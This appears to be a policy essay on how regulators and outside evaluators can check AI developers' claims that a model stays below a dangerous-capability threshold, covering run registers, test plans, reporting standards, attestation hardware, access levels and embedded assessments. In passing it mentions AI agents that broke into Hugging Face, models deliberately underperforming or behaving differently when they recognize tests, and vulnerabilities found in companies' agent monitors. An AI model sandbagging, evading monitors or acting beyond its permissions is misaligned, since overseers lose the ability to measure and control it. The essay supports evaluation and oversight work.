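A regulator can use token counts to check whether the token budget was too small. Suppose a developer stopped every attempt at 10 million tokens. If the logs record when the model solved each task, the regulator can calculate what the score would have been at 2, 5 and 8 million. If the score was still climbing steeply at 10 million, it probably understates what the model can do. The estimate is rough, because a model given its token limit may pace its work to fit, and the logs don't show what would have happened at 50 million.

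If developers object that their prompts and tools are trade secrets, officials could inspect the code in the same reading room as the transcripts. For less important tests, an outside expert could read the code there and confirm the developer's written description.

### A register of every run

A regulator can't use transcripts and settings to find a run that the developer never hands over. A register would list every run on a dangerous-capability test, with its date, model version, harness, budget and result. It would also record who stopped or discarded a run, and why. A regulator could then see whether a reported score was the only one or the lowest of five, and whether testers had reclassified a high-scoring run as debugging.

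Ordinary data cleaning can remove evidence of cancelled runs. Dubois and colleagues filtered out incomplete runs when they prepared their logs, which is normal practice. A regulator given a database cleaned this way would find no trace of a promising run that a manager had cancelled.

Academic researchers have proposed related rules for their own work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three trials and publishes only the one with a positive result. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) recommends that journal reviewers ask how many configurations the researchers tested. There appears to be no register of dangerous-capability tests at AI companies.

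A register is useful only if it is complete. The test software could add each run automatically, and the developer could send the regulator a fingerprint of the register every day, so that nobody could rewrite it later unnoticed. But staff could still test a model outside the logged system.

This would be hard to catch by monitoring the company's computers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes a way to detect secret training runs, in which a data center accounts for how it uses its chips and inspectors check that too little time is left over for a violation. Evaluations use much less computing than training runs. At AISI's average of about $10 an attempt, 400 unrecorded attempts would cost $4,000, which would hardly stand out among a large developer's computing bills. The paper also recommends interviews and whistleblower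 programs, which are more likely to work here.

A complete register, like a duty to report crossings, could make developers test less, because they could no longer withhold bad results. The regulator would therefore also need to specify required tests, minimum budgets and minimum numbers of runs, and reject any below-threshold finding that doesn't meet these requirements.

That would protect the required tests, but staff might still hesitate to explore unusual prompts if a high score could delay a release. The regulator could treat a high score in an exploratory run as a reason to repeat the test properly, but not as proof of crossing the threshold. This would reduce the risk to developers of exploring, though not remove it.

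### A test plan with cut-offs

Before testing a model, the developer could file a plan with the regulator. The plan would list the tests, harness, budget, number of runs, rules for discarding a run, and cut-offs. The regulator could then compare the final report with the plan to see whether the developer had dropped a test or raised a cut-off. A dated plan would also have settled METR's doubts about the "internal pre-registered thresholds" that OpenAI would not share.

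*Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluation developers publish a plan before they finish building a test, including how they will select or exclude tasks. For a weapons test, filing the plan confidentially with the regulator would be safer. Plans also have to allow for changes, since tools break and testers find mistakes in tasks. A developer could file each change with the date and the reason for it, ideally before knowing how it affects the score.

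A developer could follow its plan and still test weakly, for example if the plan promised only one attempt per task with a small budget. It could also try several harnesses on an early snapshot of the model and write the least effective one into the plan. The register would reveal those trials if it covered early snapshots.

### Standard reports and a list of choices

Most outsiders will never see a developer's logs, so they depend on what it chooses to report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose 28 criteria for reports on chemical and biological tests. For full marks, a report has to include:

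- the version of the model and the safeguards that were active
- the elicitation methods, including limits on tokens or time
- the number of runs behind each score and a measure of uncertainty
- results under other test conditions, or an explanation of why there are none
- the scores that would indicate a dangerous capability or its absence, and whether the developer chose them before the test.

Developers can leave out hazardous details if they give them to an independent body, such as AISI, and the body vouches for them in the report. The standard overlaps with what OpenAI asks outside evaluators to report. McCaslin and colleagues stress that the standard measures only the quality of the reporting, so an honest description of a bad test could get full marks. Under the standard, developers report how many runs went into a published score, but not how many they left out.

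*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the standard to the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all published before the standard existed. Of the 23 applicable criteria, eight were fully met by at least one report, and seven were not even partly met by any. No report gave full details of elicitation or specified what evidence would overturn its conclusion.

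One of their examples shows how much a test's format can matter. OpenAI reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59% on a version of SecureBio's virology test in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio later tested both models on a harder version that requires the model to identify every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%, an improvement the easier version had hidden. SecureBio's recommendation came out after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have known this from it, but STREAM would now require a developer to point out such a difference in format.

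Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, proposes that the AI Office keep a public list of the judgment calls developers have to make. Developers would record what they decided on each one and why. One of her examples is OpenAI's decision to count Astra's refusals as correct. She thinks the decision was defensible, but says that nothing in the system card distinguishes it from a technical detail. Signatories of the EU Code already have to explain their scoring to the AI Office, so the main benefit would be that the Office could compare developers' choices. If four companies counted refusals as correct and a fifth counted them as failures, the AI Office could ask the fifth for its reasons.

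Her proposal would not require developers to use any particular method. It would also rely on developers to describe their choices accurately, and the AI Office could check those descriptions only against transcripts and code.

### Can hardware prove which test took place?

A developer might report a score from a different model or alter the score afterwards. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, propose a safeguard against both. They use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read or change. The developer uploads its encrypted model, and the auditor uploads an encrypted test. The protected hardware runs the test, signs a certificate that links fingerprints of the model, the test program and the questions to the final score, and publishes the certificate in a public log. Users can then check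 that they are talking to the model that was tested.

This deals with some worries about secrecy, because the auditor never sees the model's weights and the developer never sees the questions. Everyone still has to trust the company that makes the hardware.

The prototype is far too slow for the tests that matter most. Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of a small Llama model, which produced 1.84 tokens a second and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens. An ordinary graphics chip ran the uncompressed model about 110 times faster and cost $0.12 for the same output. At the prototype's speed, one attempt with AISI's limit of 50 million tokens would take about ten months and cost $2,900. Schnabl and colleagues expect graphics chips with built-in protection to reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost, but when they wrote, that protection did not cover models spread over several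 chips.

A certificate also can't show that the test was good. The prototype's model scored 51.4% on a general-knowledge test, but 57.4% when the answers that the grading program couldn't read were excluded. The hardware would have certified either figure. A developer could also run the test on ordinary computers first, find the settings that give the lowest score, and use them for the certified run. Scher and Thiergart, who consider similar hardware for checks between countries, warn that evaluation science may be too immature for a verified test to establish much about a model.

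### Justifying what the records cannot show

Even if a regulator has every transcript, a complete register and a certificate for each score, and finds no errors, the developer may have used a poor harness. The records would show how much effort the developer made, including how many prompts it tried and whether the score had stopped rising, but someone would have to judge whether that effort was enough.

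*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that the developer list the assumptions behind its finding, such as that its elicitation was adequate, and justify each one. The developer would publish these justifications where that is safe, and outside experts would review them. If the developer gave no list, or the experts found the justifications inadequate, the law could stop it from continuing development.

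A developer might be able to justify its assumption about elicitation for misuse by showing that its testers had advantages over attackers. Barnett and Thiergart do not see how anyone could currently justify that assumption for a model that might act on its own. Applying their rule strictly could therefore halt a great deal of AI development.

A regulator could adopt the reporting duty with a milder penalty. If the experts rejected the justification, the developer would have to treat the model as above the threshold and add the stronger safeguards. The developer could still release the model, and the penalty would give it a reason to keep good records of its elicitation.

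## What would access to the model itself add?

A developer's logs may show a regulator that the harness was weak, or that the score was still rising when the tokens ran out. The regulator then knows that the result is probably too low, but not whether better elicitation would have put the model above the threshold. Someone has to test the model again to find out.

An outside team could start a retest with the tasks the model failed. If a model solved 45 of 100 tasks and the cut-off is 50, the team could rerun the 55 failures with a better harness and a larger budget. It should also rerun them with the developer's original set-up, because some of the failures were bad luck. If the model has a 10% chance of solving each failed task on a second attempt with the original set-up, it will solve five or six on average, enough to reach the cut-off without better elicitation. If it solves 5 with the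 old set-up and 20 with the new one, the team can credit about 15 tasks to better elicitation.

Ten attempts at each task with both set-ups would take 1,100 runs. At AISI's average of about $10 a run, that comes to $11,000, so computing costs are rarely a good reason to skip a retest.

If the team gets the model over the cut-off in a fair test, it has overturned the finding. If the team also fails, the finding becomes more believable, to a degree that depends on how likely the team was to succeed. The table assumes that a regulator who has read the developer's report sees a 30% chance that the model has the dangerous ability.

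| Chance that the team would find the ability if the model had it | Chance that the model has it, after the team finds nothing |
|---|---|
| 20% | 26% |
| 60% | 15% |
| 90% | 4% |

A team with a week and a model that refuses dangerous questions may have only a 20% chance of success, so its failure should provide little reassurance. The team's chances depend largely on what the developer lets it do.

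### How much access is enough?

Outside testers usually get black-box access, so they can send the model questions and read its answers but can't look inside it. Casper and colleagues criticized this arrangement in *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* (2024). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) builds on that criticism and also has Casper as an author. A model has far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a black-box result depends heavily on the tester's techniques. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) and backdoors (hidden behaviors triggered by a particular input).

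The 2026 paper defines three levels of access, each of which adds to the one before.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Black-box: questions and answers, with helpful-only versions, training snapshots, the model's written reasoning and the option to switch off filters | Grey-box: also fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, and log-probabilities | White-box: also the model's internal activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards a goal that the evaluator defines |
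| Developer's own tests | Statements about its runs, including any conflicting results | Detailed description of methods | Full internal reports and transcripts |
| Set-up of the product | System prompt and list of tools | Tool configurations and sampling settings | Design of the harness |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Level 1 already allows most of the elicitation that has changed scores. An evaluator can write new prompts, build a harness, raise the token budget and allow more attempts. The helpful-only version and the written reasoning help the evaluator tell a refusal from a lack of ability. An evaluator that has to wait for the release gets none of this and must work around the product's filters and usage limits.

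Level 2 adds log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. If a model gives a correct short answer once in 10,000 attempts, an evaluator would need about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can calculate the probability of that answer without repeated attempts, provided the model does not reason at length first. The method is much less useful for a long hacking task, which a model can complete in countless ways.

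Fine-tuning also starts at Level 2. Apart from open-weight models, it is most relevant to models whose developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Evaluators have to choose the training data carefully, because if the data contain the hazardous knowledge itself, a high score may show what someone could teach the model rather than what it already knew.

At Level 3, evaluators can read a model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works. They can train a simple detector on these numbers to look for signs that the model is deliberately underperforming. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, wants white-box access partly because any evaluator's results are weaker evidence if the model recognizes tests and behaves differently in them. But the evidence for white-box methods comes from models with public weights. When Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues wrote their paper, no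 outside evaluator had tried these methods on a closed model.

The 2024 argument therefore seems strongest for backdoors and deliberate underperformance. For ordinary under-elicitation, the largest known gains came from harnesses, budgets and repeated attempts, all of which an evaluator can vary with black-box access to a helpful-only model.

The levels rank information by sensitivity, which doesn't quite match the order in which someone checking a below-threshold finding would want it. An evaluator needs the design of the harness and the transcripts of the developer's tests to work out what the developer left untried, but gets both only at Level 3. Companies don't have to give the same level of access to everything, so a regulator could ask for Level 1 or 2 access to the model and Level 3 information about the tests. OpenAI once gave METR very minimal information, an assurance that METR's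 findings did not contradict the company's internal results. Such an assurance is easy for a developer to give, and outsiders can hardly check it.

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues also intend the levels as an interpretation of the EU Code, which requires "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the term precisely. They think Level 1 is the minimum under the Code and Level 2 is "clearly within reach" for leading companies, but acknowledge that others could read the Code differently.

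### Working inside the company

In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in the developer's offices. American regulators station at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear plant and keep a permanent presence at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) argues for a similar arrangement at AI companies. GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, led the work.

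METR has taken part in three such exercises, two of them with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety.

| Company | Reported | People and time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2026 | One METR employee, three weeks | Some of the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents |
| OpenAI | August 2026 | Three investigators from METR and Redwood, six days | The behavior of the agents that broke into Hugging Face |
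| OpenAI | October 2026 | One METR employee and one Redwood employee, three weeks | The system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents for misaligned behavior |

The exercise at Anthropic uncovered several vulnerabilities that the company had not known about, and Anthropic fixed one of them within 24 hours. METR reports that the October exercise at OpenAI, held after the GovAI-led paper appeared, also found new vulnerabilities.

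The August investigation shows how quickly a small team can run out of capacity. According to Semafor, the investigators collected about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also could not question the model involved or inspect the relevant infrastructure data directly. OpenAI had planned for two days but agreed to two more visits so that the team could clear up questions and fix weaknesses in its draft.

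Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised more access. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He also committed Anthropic to hosting an outside review team with "ongoing access", including desks, company laptops and permissions similar to those of Anthropic's risk staff. Sam Altman then promised employee-like access at OpenAI. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support without making the same commitment.

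Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose terms for such arrangements:

- **Access.** Evaluators see what the company's own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see. The company grants further requests unless it has a specific reason to refuse, which it must share with the evaluators.
- **Publication.** Evaluators publish a detailed report at least every quarter and keep editorial control. The company may redact sensitive information, but not a finding that is merely unfavorable, and the evaluators say whether a redaction affects their conclusions.
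- **Escalation.** Findings go to a named senior employee responsible for safety, and serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. Reporting to government is a later step, for cases where everything else has failed.

These terms would give evaluators more control than METR had in most of its earlier reviews. The escalation route is less suitable for below-threshold findings, because a developer could release the model while its board was still considering the evaluators' objection. The evaluators would therefore need permission to tell the regulator before release.

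#### What would an assessment of elicitation need?

All three exercises examined how companies use or monitor AI internally, and none examined a below-threshold finding. Charnock, Williams and colleagues leave out pre-release testing because it usually needs only a remote connection to the finished model, though they list capability tests as a possible extension.

They are right that an outside team can run a retest remotely. But someone judging the developer's elicitation also has to know what its testers tried and abandoned, and whether engineers elsewhere in the company get better results from the same model. It is much easier to learn this inside the company. An evaluator would need:

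- the model as released, a helpful-only version, and the developer's harness and grading program, so that it can reproduce the reported score before changing anything
- the best harness that anyone at the company uses, including the teams that use AI for research
- the logs of every run, with the reasons for discarding any of them
- private conversations with the people who ran the tests
- enough computing for budgets well above the developer's, and permission to fine-tune
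- some tasks that the developer has never seen
- a written rule, agreed in advance, for when to stop and what result would reverse the finding.

Conversations with the testers might be the most valuable part of this access. An evaluator could ask each tester what they would try with another month, and then try it. If five testers independently name the same missing tool, the developer probably under-elicited the model. Testers will answer frankly only if the company has given them written permission, particularly after OpenAI's dismissals.

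One or two people could not do all this for biology, cybersecurity and AI research at once. A more realistic start would be one threshold at one company, with a specialist in the subject and an engineer who builds harnesses. They could develop their methods on training snapshots and keep the last week for the final model.

### Who should design and run the tests?

Regulators, public institutes, paid auditors and independent nonprofits could all do the work, and each has a different weakness.

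| Who tests | How it gets access | Skill | Main threat to its independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | By law, in the EU | Probably needs outside experts | Political pressure |
| Public institute, such as AISI | With the developer's consent | Strong, especially in cybersecurity | Needs developers' goodwill |
| Paid auditor | By contract, or through a required audit | Varies | Wants the developer to hire it again |
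| Independent nonprofit, such as METR | With the developer's consent | Strong, but few staff | Needs developers' goodwill and donors' money |

Requiring a developer's consent limits outside evaluation in practice. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar?* (2024) found that companies decided for themselves whether and how to have their models evaluated, and that evaluators without an existing relationship with a company got limited access. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* says that Apollo Research, METR and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation all lack the time and model access for rigorous testing. The US center's inclusion suggests that being part of a government doesn't solve the problem if access still depends on consent.

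Money seems to be less of an obstacle than it was for METR, the best-known nonprofit, which raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. That would pay for a great many retests, but it wouldn't quickly increase the number of people who know both how to build a harness and how a virology laboratory works.

Donor funding also draws criticism. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long been concerned about AI risk. Other critics object that staff move between evaluators and developers. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* replied that financial regulation has the same problem because expertise is rare. The commenter thought it fairer to criticise particular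 decisions, and took more seriously the worry that evaluators who speak out could lose access to models.

Rules can reduce some of these risks. For one year after they leave their jobs, American law bars certain senior bank examiners from taking paid work at a bank they supervised. A similar rule for AI evaluators would make a future job offer less tempting, but it could also discourage good candidates from becoming evaluators. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025) proposes that national authorities accredit outside evaluators. California's legislature has advanced a bill, SB 813, on independent verification organizations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

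An accredited auditor paid by developers would still want repeat business. If it finds one client's model above a threshold, it may lose several other clients, who will prefer a more lenient auditor. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the auditor and paying it from a fee on all developers.

A retest should include both the developer's tasks and new ones designed by outsiders. Outsiders who rerun only the developer's tasks will miss whatever the developer overlooked, and those who use only their own can't tell whether the developer's reported score was too low. In Europe, the most promising arrangement is probably for the AI Office to use its legal power to secure access and appoint a nonprofit or public institute to do the retest. The institute's experts would not need the developer's consent for that test, although they might still want its goodwill for the next one.

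### What are the objections?

#### Security

An evaluator with access to a helpful-only model could realistically misuse it, or lose its login details to someone who would. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits* reports that attackers stole a METR access key and used it for three weeks, spending credits that a developer had supplied for free. The key gave access only to public models, and METR found no evidence that the attackers reached sensitive information. If it had given access to a helpful-only model, the attackers could have used a model that rarely refuses requests for those three weeks.

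Evaluators rarely need to hold the weights, because they can fine-tune a model and read some of its internal data through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This access still leaks a little information, since log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's architecture. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes checking authorization for every request and limiting each researcher to transcripts from models they have permission to see. For the most dangerous versions, working on the developer's premises is safer than remote access.

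#### Confidentiality on both sides

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that evaluators, too, may need to keep their test questions secret from the developer, which could otherwise train its next model on them.

This conflicts with the usual security measures for embedded work. If evaluators use company laptops, and the company logs their activity and screens their notes, it can see every question they ask. The evaluators could retire any task they use on site and write new ones for the next model, but that is expensive. EU rules let the Commission have such logging switched off, and protected hardware may eventually hide each side's secrets from the other. Until then, a sensible compromise is to run the developer's own tasks on site and keep a smaller secret set for remote testing.

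Evaluators also face legal risks. *AI system access for researchers and other third parties*, by NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, notes that outside researchers may face claims for infringing copyright or breaching contracts or terms of service. Several commenters proposed legal protection for research into AI risks. A contract for an embedded assessment can include such protection for work within the agreed scope.

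#### Delays

Twenty business days is four weeks, more than a third of the eleven weeks between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2. A developer that waited that long before each release would fall behind a competitor that did not. Evaluators can shorten the wait by starting on training snapshots, but the final model may differ, so they would still have to repeat the most important tests on it.

A regulator could also save full retests for close results, such as Astra's on the AAV test, which a modest improvement in elicitation might have changed. It should also occasionally retest a model that looks far below the threshold. Otherwise a developer could avoid scrutiny by testing badly enough to produce a very low score.

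#### Reluctant companies

In 2025 companies gave outside evaluators limited access to their models. Evaluators got about a week with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, and no leading company appears to have given anyone more than 20 business days. The promises of September 2026 go much further. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had already backed mandatory outside testing with the power to block releases.

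But a company can withdraw a voluntary promise, or interpret it narrowly, once evaluators start to find problems. In *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, Aswad (2026) asks whether Anthropic's approach will create meaningful oversight. Voluntary schemes also penalise the companies that join, because only they risk embarrassing findings. A legal requirement would treat all developers alike.

#### The developer knows its model best

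A developer's staff have worked with the model for months and may have tools that outsiders lack, so a new team could easily elicit less capability than the staff did. This is a good reason not to treat an outsider's failure to elicit more as strong confirmation of a below-threshold finding.

Outsiders' unfamiliarity with a model is a fairly weak reason to refuse a retest. They can start from the developer's best harness instead of building their own, and a single large improvement in the score is enough to expose a problem. Google's Project Zero raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo on one of Meta's cyber tests from 5% to 100%. Outsiders also have no launch date to meet and, unless they fear losing access, less reason than the developer to hope for a low score.

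#### Access is not evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) asks how to ensure that the access companies have promised produces useful results. An evaluator could spend a year inside a company and still be unable to say whether its models are safe. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" goes beyond what the science can yet support. Companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

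A below-threshold finding is easier to check than most when the developer has published a test, a score and a cut-off. An outside team can then retest the model to find out whether more effort would have raised the score past the cut-off, but not whether the cut-off marks the point where a model becomes dangerous.
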